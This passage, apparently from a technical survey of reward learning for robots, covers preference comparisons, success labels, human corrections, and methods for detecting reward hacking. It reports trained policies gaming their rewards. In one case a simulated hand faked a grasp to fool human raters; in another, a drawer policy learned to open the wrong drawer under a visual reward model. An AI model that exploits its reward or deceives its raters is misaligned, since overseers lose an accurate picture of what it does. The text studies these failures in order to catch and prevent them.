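Someone still had to write much of the reward, as instructions to the raters. For the one-legged Hopper, raters had to judge clips first by movement to the right and use height as a tie-breaker. For the reaching arm, they had to rank a clip in which the arm stayed at a middling distance from the target above one in which it was near for a while and then far. These are the same kinds of decision as the 54 mm threshold, but written for people instead of coded into a simulator. The researchers also removed a penalty for large motor torques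 from the programmed rewards, since raters cannot see torque.

The method is most useful for behaviour that has no programmed reward. In less than an hour, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. They used 800 to teach a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg. They made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye.

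Training the reward model on comparisons worked much better for the robots than training it on numerical scores, partly because reward sizes vary so much. Clips were also far more useful for training it than single frames, since raters need a moment to understand even a short scene.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Manipulation tasks can need far more than 700 comparisons. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that an earlier method, PEBBLE, needs 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. At four seconds each, that is about 28 hours of continuous rating.

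Choosing more informative comparisons can reduce the number of labels needed. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This made the results worse in some tasks. Hejna and Sadigh found that it helped with opening a drawer but made no difference in several other tasks. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes two extensions. Software can choose a batch of questions at once, or raters can rank several clips instead of comparing two. Ranking four clips gives a preference for each of six pairs.

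Demonstrations can also replace some of the questions put to raters. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) first trains the policy to imitate an expert, so raters don't have to judge random behavior, and then trains the reward model on both the demonstrations and the raters' choices. If a demonstration is always better than the agent's attempt, any pair of the two can be labeled without a rater. That assumption fails once the agent becomes better than the demonstrator.

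Hejna and Sadigh saved the most labels by reusing other tasks. Opening a window is similar to opening a door, so a reward model that has learned about one should need few labels for the other. They pretrained on ten tasks with MAML, a technique that searches for starting weights that adapt to a new task after a few training steps. Their method then learned most of six new tasks with a twentieth of PEBBLE's labels. A twentieth of 25,000 labels is 1,250, or about 83 minutes of rating. However, the pretraining used 1.5 million labels (ten tasks, 25 variations of each, and 6,000 comparisons per variation). These were all computed from programmed rewards, so someone had already written a reward for each of the ten tasks.

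### Why robot motion is hard to rate

The pairs of clips that would be most informative for a reward model may be impossible for people to judge. Reward models tend to disagree about clips near the border between better and worse, and when Hejna and Sadigh showed such pairs to people, the clips often looked identical. They might differ only slightly in the angle of a joint. In response, the researchers let users skip a pair, mixed in more randomly chosen pairs, and trained the policy for longer between sessions. Skipped pairs still counted towards the total number of questions.

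Clips can also come from different stages of a task. If one shows the gripper reaching neatly for the middle handle and the other shows a half-open drawer jamming, the rater has to weigh good technique against progress. Whole rollouts avoid this problem but take longer to watch. Video also does not show how hard a finger is pressing, and a single viewpoint can mislead people, as when a simulated hand only seemed to grasp a ball.

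Even when raters can see clearly what a robot did, they have to decide what "better" means. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses a spatula properly but drops the toast. Two careful raters could easily choose differently, and so could one rater on different days.

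Hejna and Sadigh measured how reliable people's answers were by comparing them with a programmed reward that the people could not see. Four users each gave 48 answers per policy on a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a hidden target. The method worked well when a user agreed with the programmed reward at least 75 per cent of the time, and less well below that. An answer that is right 75 per cent of the time carries about 0.19 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an answer that is always right, so it takes about five of the less reliable answers to replace a perfect one. All four users were familiar with robot learning, and the target was a single point. Agreement would probably be lower for a question such as which of two shirts is folded more neatly.

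### Programmed stand-ins for raters

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, note that because of the cost of human labels, most studies on learning robot behaviour from preferences get their labels from a programmed reward, often called an oracle, and use real people only for a few informal demonstrations. The artificial labels of 2017 came from an oracle of this kind. An oracle answers instantly, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times, and the programmed reward gives them an exact measure of success.

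Unlike a person, an oracle reads exact positions from the simulator and never gets tired or skips a question, so the number of labels the method needs with an oracle is best read as a minimum. If human labels are half as useful, as they were on some of the 2017 tasks, people would have to supply twice as many.

Labels without noise can also leave out useful information. When two clips are almost equally good, people split roughly evenly between them, which trains the reward model to give them similar rewards. An oracle always picks the slightly better clip, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Zhu and colleagues cite work arguing that noise-free labels can therefore be a poor guide to real preferences.

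An oracle also requires a task that already has a programmed reward. A study that uses only oracle labels shows that a method can recover a known rule from comparisons, but it provides no direct evidence that the method can learn qualities such as tidiness or gentleness, for which no rule exists.

The twentyfold saving was measured with feedback from an oracle rather than people. Hejna and Sadigh's tests with people covered four simpler tasks, mostly with one expert user and two training runs per method. Their method still beat PEBBLE on three of the four. PEBBLE also made some progress on closing a door, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough. They also ran policies on a physical Franka arm, but these were trained in simulation, starting from reward models pretrained on artificial labels. With their method, the arm ended closer to its target than with PEBBLE, but it was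 still 5.6 to 18.8 cm away on average, outside their own limits for success.

### Success labels and scores

The simplest alternative to comparing attempts is to ask a person whether each one worked. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), of the company Physical Intelligence, used this method in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* to train a vision-language-action model on espresso making, laundry folding and box assembly. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the end, then 0 if the attempt succeeded or a large negative number if it failed. The return from any point in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left, so a reward built from a single yes-or-no label also favours speed.

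A value network learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. If the robot fumbles the coffee handle, the prediction drops, and the actions just before the drop get a negative advantage. Amin and colleagues train the model to imitate every action in the data, good or bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. During deployment, the input always contains "Advantage: positive", so the model produces the kind of action that went with better results. They do not use PPO, which is hard to apply to flow-matching models and cannot easily reuse old data.

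Unlike a success label, a score can distinguish an excellent result from a barely acceptable one. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had one expert score each of a robot arm's peels from 0 to 9. The expert also put each half-second of peeling into one of six thickness categories. The researchers trained a reward model to predict a weighted mix of the two. They then froze the original policy and trained a small network to adjust its movements, giving more weight to the parts of the demonstrations with higher rewards.

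The success rate rose from 60 to 100 per cent for peeling apples and from 80 to 100 per cent for peeling potatoes. With five trials for each, that is two more apples and one more potato, so the average scores are more informative. They rose from 3.8 to 7.1 for apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 for potatoes. Both kinds of label were necessary. With only the thickness labels, success on apples fell to 40 per cent, and with only the overall scores it fell to zero. On unseen examples, the reward model ranked more than 90 per cent of pairs in the same order as the expert. The model learned one person's standard well, but the study did not test whether other people share it.

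### Corrections during a rollout

A person can also take over when the robot is about to fail. This shows the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, and ordinary demonstrations rarely include such recoveries.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that combines human corrections with reinforcement learning on a physical robot. For each task, an operator first spends around five minutes steering the robot through about ten attempts to collect 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier trained on these images serves as a simple visual reward model and gives a reward of 1 when it detects success. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations and supervises training with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in any direction.

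The algorithm draws half of each training batch from a store of human data and half from a store of the robot's own experience. Corrections go into both stores, so they get extra weight. The operator intervenes often at first and almost never by the end. The researchers advise against long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the value network overestimate the value of the situations where the operator took over.

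HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task, including inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a car dashboard. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for a timing belt task that took 6 hours. Imitation learning, given the same number of demonstrations and corrections in most tasks, had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation learning. The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the tasks.

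| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards and 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Imitation learning | 29 | 41 | 46 |

Human corrections were decisive in the dashboard task but did not help in the pan task, where the movement is so quick that a person can hardly intervene. Imitating the corrections did not make the robot reliable, so it also had to learn from rewards.

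Amin and colleagues used corrections on longer tasks, lasting from a few minutes to about ten. They always assign a corrected action a positive advantage, assuming that the expert is right. Practice on the physical robot more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so the practice improved a policy that was already capable. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same method to humanoid robots in shops.

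Corrections have limits as a source of reward. Amin and colleagues note that a takeover disrupts the robot's behaviour, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the success labels for the rest.

Zhu and colleagues found in simulation that policies generally learn less from late corrections than from prompt ones. If the operator of a self-driving car brakes just before hitting a tree, the policy learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road. An operator who takes over only after the gripper has hooked the upper drawer shows the policy how to let go, but not how to aim for the middle handle. Zhu and colleagues treat each takeover as an implicit comparison, in which a stretch of driving that led to a takeover counts as worse than one that did not. The Bradley-Terry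 formula turns these pairs into a penalty for the policy to avoid. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also tries to get more from each correction, by shaping the value network around the actions the person chose.

### Comments and named preferences

Torne and colleagues keep the side-by-side comparison but let raters explain in words what they liked. The rater names the qualities to compare, such as speed, hygiene or damage to the toast, and chooses a winner on each. A single reward model receives the video and the name of a quality, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to each quality separately. The network starts from a pretrained vision-language model, so what it learns about "fast" can also apply to "speed".

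The policy then imitates all the recorded rollouts with their scores written into the instruction, as in "fold the shorts, quality of first fold: 2.2, fast: 1.2". At test time the user asks for high scores in the instruction. For the drawer task, the qualities might be "opened the middle drawer", "left the other drawers alone" and "gentle". If the robot opened the right drawer but handled it roughly, a rater could give it credit for opening the drawer and a low score for "gentle".

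The researchers tested this on a physical Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The table gives average success rates. Both versions with one overall preference trained the policy the same way. One had the same number of video pairs, and the other had roughly the same number of labels, which took more human time.

| Task | Imitation plus successful rollouts | One preference, same pairs | One preference, similar labels | Named preferences |
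|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Plating toast | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Folding shorts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Cube into the requested bowl | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The cube task favours the new method because the user names one of three bowls at test time. The other methods have no input for this and did about as well as chance. Without that task, the difference is still large, with averages of 0.73 for named preferences and about 0.4 for the best alternative. Asking for a single overall preference, the standard question from 2017, worked no better on these tasks than imitating the successful rollouts.

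For the toast task, raters compared 295 pairs and produced more than 1,477 labels, using 41 different names for the qualities they judged. Each label took a little over half as long as a single overall preference, but each pair yielded five labels and so took about 2.7 times as long. The qualities they judged changed as the robot improved. When it folded shorts, raters first checked whether each fold happened at all and later looked for wrinkles.

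Scoring each quality separately also allowed combinations that were absent from the demonstrations. In a simulated task, the demonstrations included fast and slow placements on a left peg but only slow ones on the right. With both "right peg" and "fast" requested, the policy took 253 steps, compared with more than 390 for policies trained on one preference. The user still has to choose sensible target scores, and can steer each policy only by the qualities used in its training.

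### Compared with RLHF for chatbots

Chatbot training uses the same formula and much the same loop, but its raters can see and reread everything the model produced, though they may still miss a false claim. A rater comparing two robot clips sees the effects of the robot's actions from only one or two angles and can't see the forces involved.

A robot clip can be quicker to judge than a written answer. The 2017 raters needed three to five seconds per pair of clips, whereas reading two 300-word answers at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, before checking any facts. This advantage disappears when raters have to watch a whole rollout to judge the quality they are rating. They can skim a long answer, but speeding up a video makes it harder to judge whether a movement was gentle. New clips from a physical robot also take longer to collect than new text, because the robot has to perform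 each attempt in real time.

Raters are easier to check in robotics than in many chatbot tasks. A simulator or a ruler can show whether the middle drawer is open 54 mm, so researchers can measure how often people are right and whether a learned reward leads to the intended result. Chatbots have similar tests for mathematics and code, but there are none for whether advice was kind or an explanation clear, or for a robot's manners or the neatness of a fold. For these qualities, human judgement is both the source of the reward and the only way to check it.

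## Checking a reward for exploits before and during training

A reward can be wrong whether it comes from a written rule or from people's judgements, and training often finds the mistake because exploiting it is easier than doing the task. This is reward hacking, which Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define for a single policy update. An update from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ induces reward hacking if

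$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

Here $R$ is the reward used in training, $R^*$ is the reward the designers want, and $J$ is the expected return under each. Nobody can apply this test directly, because a team that could compute $R^*$ would train on it. Instead, people check for reward hacking using partial measurements of $R^*$, such as how often the upper drawer opens.

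### What policies exploit

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in unexpected ways. Dharna, Lu and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, and acknowledge that the two overlap. For robots, it helps to specify further whether the problem is in the physics engine, the written rule, the rater's view or a network that stands in for the rater.

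The best-known physics exploits come from a 2020 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps. The seekers then learned to jump from a ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, even when they were off the ground. The hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall. In an earlier version without outer walls, the hiders had picked up a wall and run away behind it indefinitely. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the play area and penalising agents that left it.

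In the surfing case, the reward was correct, since the seekers did find the hiders, but the simulator allowed something the designers had assumed was impossible. A learned world model can have even more errors of this kind. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom and learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which does not work in the real game.

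A written rule can fail even in a perfectly accurate simulator. Opryshko and colleagues cite a 2017 example from Popov and colleagues, in which a robot has to stack blocks and is rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face. The robot can earn this reward by flipping the block over without stacking it. Turning a 5 cm cube upside down raises its bottom face by 5 cm, as much as placing it on another 5 cm cube. The stacking rule described earlier prevents this because it limits the cube's tilt and requires contact with the block underneath.

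Agents in the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again. This reward had the same fault as the one in the bicycle simulation. A potential based on shield strength would have subtracted that reward each time the shields recovered.

Human raters can misjudge a behaviour when their view of it is limited. In one of the 2017 experiments with human comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and raters watched from a single camera angle. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. Training made such clips more common because they won their comparisons, which required no intention to deceive. A contact reading from the simulator would have revealed the false grasp immediately, but the raters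 had only the video. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Networks that stand in for raters

Researchers have begun to train visual reward models, which score rollouts from camera images, to work across many tasks and robots. These models can inherit a rater's limited view and add mistakes of their own, so it matters how they were trained.

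Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to score a video from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Large collections of robot video consist almost entirely of successful demonstrations, which all received a 5, so the researchers created examples of failure from the same videos in two ways. They used language models to write new instructions that a video would fulfil only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could become a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, so that the task looked unfinished. A vision-language model then checked whether each score matched its video.

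Human scores came from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators watched robot policies and rated their progress from 0 to 100. The full training set had 45,072 scored examples. People checked every example in the test set but not the artificial labels used for training. Even so, removing the artificial failures from training raised the smaller version's average error on the test set from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

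Robometer, from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, learned from more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people. It also starts from Qwen3-VL, and it predicts three things: progress at each frame, whether the task has succeeded, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. Most of its labels follow automatically from how the videos were made:

- In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$, and only the last frame counts as a success.
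- A successful demonstration beats a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video that matches the instruction beats a video of a different task, whose progress is set to 0.
- A video played forwards beats one that is partly rewound, as if the robot had undone its work.

Robometer relied on people's judgements in the choice of demonstrations, the sorting of attempts into successes and failures, and the progress scores that some datasets already had, but nobody had to compare pairs of videos for it. No person had judged the drawer policy's own rollouts, so the score on that task depends on how well those earlier judgements generalise.

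Both models have worked on physical robots. Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm to pull out a drawer and to move a toy monkey onto a towel, with 20 test trials per task. Success on the drawer task rose from 10 to 80 per cent with RoboReward's scores and to 90 per cent with a person labelling each attempt. Success on the monkey task rose from 5 to 50 per cent with RoboReward and to 75 per cent with human labels. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve the π0 model on a physical arm. Success rose from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent under RoboReward, which frequently gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

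Robometer's training pairs with mismatched instructions were meant to prevent this mistake. But two videos with different instructions usually differ in other ways too, such as the room, the objects and the movement, so a network can often pick the video that matches "open the middle drawer" without learning to distinguish one drawer from another.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

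Luo and colleagues trained a policy on such a model, Robometer, in the drawer task. The policy learned to open the wrong drawer more often, even though Robometer passed two common tests for trusting a visual reward model. It scored successes above failures, and the policy's success rate rose during training.

The researchers trained the supervised policy with PPO, rewarding it at the end of each rollout with Robometer's estimated probability of success. They did five runs with this reward and five with the simulator's task-completion signal, which here gave partial credit for a partly open drawer. They then tested every policy on the same 512 starting seeds. The table shows the change from the supervised policy in percentage points. Each figure is uncertain by about three to five points.

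| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | All rollouts that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| Robometer, its published method | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| RoboReward, larger version | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Task-completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs but stayed about level in the runs that used the task-completion signal. Three further runs of each kind gave similar results. Robometer's published method rewards progress at every step and stops once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, 89 per cent of wrong-object failures reached this threshold, compared with only 73 per cent of successes.

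The last column also includes rollouts that opened both drawers, which count as successes. Across all eight Robometer runs, about half of the additional successes opened both drawers, compared with about a quarter for the task-completion signal. A rising success rate therefore hid an increase in attempts on the wrong drawer and many successes that also opened it.

Whether this meets the formal definition of reward hacking depends on how much opening the wrong drawer matters. Under the $S - 0.5W$ part of the drawer reward, the Robometer policies improved slightly, by $0.102 - 0.5 \times 0.157 \approx 0.02$. With a penalty above about 0.65, the same policies would be worse than the one they started from. The improvement may be worth it if the drawer holds towels, but probably not if it holds medicines.

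The effect also appeared on a physical arm. The researchers built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and tested three Robometer policies and three task-completion policies without further training. They ran 120 trials across the three policies for each reward, and another 120 for the supervised policy.

| Policy on the physical arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
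| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the task-completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The size of the 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points, but every Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer more often than any non-Robometer policy.

### Why an accurate reward model missed it

A common way to test a reward model is to calculate how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Robometer got 0.850 on the supervised policy's rollouts, which looks good. But 83 per cent of the failures were ordinary ones, in which the arm usually achieved little, and Robometer could easily tell these from successes. Against wrong-object failures alone, its result was close to guessing:

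$$0.83 \times 0.914 + 0.17 \times 0.539 \approx 0.850$$

The first term is for ordinary failures and the second is for wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures are rarer and have so little weight in the average that the overall figure would look good even if Robometer could not detect them.

Luo and colleagues then changed the instruction while keeping the videos the same. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell to almost zero, so its scores do depend on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, by a smaller margin. Both models could detect that a drawer was opening but not whether it was the right one. The researchers recommend adding training examples that show the same action on a different object in the same scene.

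### The exponential rule

The failure would be easy to explain if Robometer preferred the wrong drawer, but on the supervised policy's rollouts it gave successes slightly higher scores. The explanation comes from how training with a KL penalty redistributes probability. Let $q_i$ be the probability of rollout $i$ under the starting policy, $p_i$ its probability after training, and $r_i$ its reward. Training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ maximises

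$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so increasing one means decreasing others. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one rollout to another brings no benefit, which means that the derivative with respect to $p_i$ must be the same for every rollout:

$$r_i - \beta \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \beta = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $p_i$ gives

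$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rollout's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r_i/\beta}$, and then everything is rescaled. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a larger shift.

For the supervised drawer policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for other failures. The next table applies the rule with $\beta = 0.5$, chosen only for illustration, and treats every rollout as scoring its class's mean.

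| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | Multiplier $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while other failures become less common. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the average for all rollouts. Wrong-object failures score 0.61, far above the average of 0.32, so they become more common even though successes score higher, at 0.64. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, wrong-object failures would score below the average, and their share would fall from 14.1 to about 7 per cent at the same $\beta$.

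The rule only approximates the actual runs, which controlled the size of each PPO update instead of using this exact penalty. Luo and colleagues applied it to the individual scores and set $\beta$ to match the increase in reward from training. For Robometer, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the average increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For the task-completion signal, it predicted that wrong-object failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9, which is within the margin of error of no change. One reason for such differences is that the rule only redistributes probability among rollouts the starting policy already produces, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

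Stronger optimisation can also make success fall. The outcome then depends on which rollouts score highest, so class averages become less useful. The researchers tested this with a simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for a frozen diffusion network. In one run with GRPO and Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Monitoring the success rate would have revealed this problem, unlike the milder one in the main runs.

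### A check before training

Because the rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts, it can warn of a problem before any reward training. The check has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

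On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so it is compared with the average of all the others. On the stacking task, a decoy cube stood near the red cube that the arm had to stack. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and only those two outcomes are compared.

Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. With a similar red decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the check predicted that training would increase wrong stacks. They rose from 20 to 69 per cent. The researchers predicted no increase for two other arrangements, one with the two cubes swapped and one with a mix of red and blue decoys. In both, wrong stacks disappeared during training, and success reached 88 and 84 per cent respectively. Training with Robometer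 could therefore succeed or fail depending on where the cubes stood, and a single accuracy figure for the reward model would not show this.

The check's predictions were correct for all nine sets of training runs, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. The check also worked on video from the physical arm, where Robometer gave the supervised policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all the policy's trials. The check needs at most 512 rollouts, few enough for a person to label by hand, and a simulator can supply the labels if one is available.

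The main limitation is that someone has to think of the failure and define it in the second step. The check would miss an arm that opens the correct drawer by striking the cabinet, unless "struck the cabinet" were one of the labels. The evidence for the check is also limited to two simulated tasks and one task on a physical robot, all with a clear wrong object nearby.

### A repair by re-rendering

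If the check rejects a reward, limiting how far training moves the policy doesn't solve the problem. Wrong-object failures grew steadily as the Robometer policies moved away from the starting policy, so stopping earlier would only have made the increase smaller. Scoring each video under both instructions and subtracting the upper drawer's score from the middle drawer's made the reward worse, because Robometer already confused the two drawers.

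Luo and colleagues instead changed the images. After each rollout, they restored the simulator state for each of Robometer's eight frames, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the frame again. If the arm had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed all the drawers in their starting positions, with the arm in front of them. Robometer then scored these images as usual, without any new labels or training.

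The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the reward passed the check. The table compares policies trained on the original and re-rendered images.

| Task | Measure | Original images | Re-rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drawer | Change in success | +10.2 points | +14.1 points |
| Simulated drawer | Change in wrong-object failures | +10.9 points | +1.9 points |
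| Simulated stacking, decoy in the favoured position | Wrong stacks after training | 69% | 0% |
| Physical drawer | Success | 17.5% | 18.3% |
| Physical drawer | Wrong-object failures | 24.2% | 10.8% |

Two control experiments support the explanation. Rendering the images a second time without moving the objects back still led to more wrong-object failures, so returning the objects to their places made the difference. Giving no reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm was far too strict. In 85 of the supervised policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by at least that much, and training under this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

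Re-rendering requires a complete simulator state, so it can't be used to train on a physical robot. The physical-robot policies in the table learned in simulation. Re-rendering also requires a list of the objects that the instruction names, which is easy for "open the middle drawer" but much harder for "tidy the room". Because the images hide every change to other objects, an arm that also opens another drawer looks just as good as one that opens only the middle drawer. If such side effects matter, the reward needs a separate penalty for them.

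Another fix is to train a small classifier on labelled outcomes from the task itself. The researchers fitted one to 384 simulator-labelled rollouts and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. Training a drawer policy with this reward raised its success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. This worked slightly better than the re-rendered reward, which was tested from a different starting policy, but each new task would need its own labels.

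### Checks during training

Checking the starting policy can't reveal behaviour it hasn't learned yet. Box surfing, for instance, appeared only after the agents had learned to use ramps. Engineers therefore need to keep checking as the policy changes, and to use different checks for different exploits.

The simplest check is to track a measure that the reward does not use. On the drawer task, this could be the share of rollouts that open the upper drawer, or the contact force. Such measures are good at catching flaws in a written rule or a visual reward model. Tracking the block's orientation would have exposed the flipped block, tracking contact would have exposed the false grasp, and tracking the distance travelled would have exposed the text-to-motion model that learned to stand still. A measure helps only if someone has thought to record it, and it has to stay out of the reward because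 the policy may learn to exploit it once training optimises it.

Opryshko and colleagues automated a related idea. Before adding a new experience to the training data, their method predicts the policy that would result with and without it. The method scores both predicted policies using an earlier estimate of the reward, learned from data without exploits, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In MuJoCo tasks with planted exploits, such as a hidden button that gave a robot arm 50 extra points, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. But random behaviour could supply the exploit-free data because these exploits were so unlikely to occur by chance. On the drawer task, 14 per cent of the starting policy's rollouts were already wrong-object failures, so its own data would teach the estimate to reward them.

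Testing in a second simulator is mainly useful for finding exploits of the physics. If a policy depends on a quirk of one engine, its success rate should drop in another, as happened to the text-to-motion models when they moved from IsaacGym to MuJoCo. A drop can also have a cause other than an exploit, such as a different friction setting. Some physics exploits would still work in the second simulator. A different engine might stop the hiders from forcing a ramp through a wall, but box surfing came from how the designers had let the agents move, and it would probably reappear if that design stayed the same. A faulty rule or reward model would also behave much the same, because the engineers would carry it over to the new simulator.

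An engineer can check a suspicious rollout, such as one with an unusually high reward or a sudden jump in speed, by running its recorded commands again with a shorter time step. If an object passed through a wall only because the simulator calculated contacts too rarely, the shorter step should prevent it. Small differences in contact can also make a genuine grasp fail, because the arm repeats old commands without reacting to what happens, so it helps to replay some ordinary successes for comparison. Replaying the saved states from a second camera angle reveals behaviour that only looks right from the original viewpoint, and would have exposed the hand in front of the object.

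Having people watch samples is the best protection against exploits that nobody has predicted. In another StarCraft II experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well, but the researchers watched the agents and saw that they were running outside the area where the learned policy had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles for them.

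People watching rollouts, like people rating them, can miss what the camera doesn't show. They can also miss rare behaviour. If 1 per cent of rollouts contain an exploit, a person who watches 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing one, and would need to watch about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Watching the rollouts with the highest rewards is usually more efficient, because successful exploits get high rewards. In one set of nearly 21,000 drawer rollouts, wrong-object failures made up 17 per cent of the total but 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest.

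## Carrying simulator-trained behaviour over to physical robots

A policy can pass all of these checks in simulation and still do worse on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet, but the supervised drawer policy succeeded in only 10.8 per cent of physical trials, compared with 17.2 per cent of simulated rollouts, a sim-to-real gap of 6.4 percentage points.

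*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the differences between simulation and reality from the drop in performance they cause when a policy moves to a physical robot. Nobody can remove every difference, but a policy that tolerates the remaining ones can still work well. Engineers therefore try to make the simulator more accurate and the policy less sensitive to the simulator's errors.

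### Where the gap comes from

Simulating contact is a particular problem for robots that handle objects. Most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and use a simple formula for friction, whereas real surfaces give under pressure and their friction changes with speed. These differences often make the physical robot's grasp slip or become unstable. A real drawer may stick on its rail and then jump forward, so that a finger slides off a handle it held securely in simulation. Even a good formula needs the right values, and a policy trained on a simulated drawer that is too light will pull the real one too weakly.

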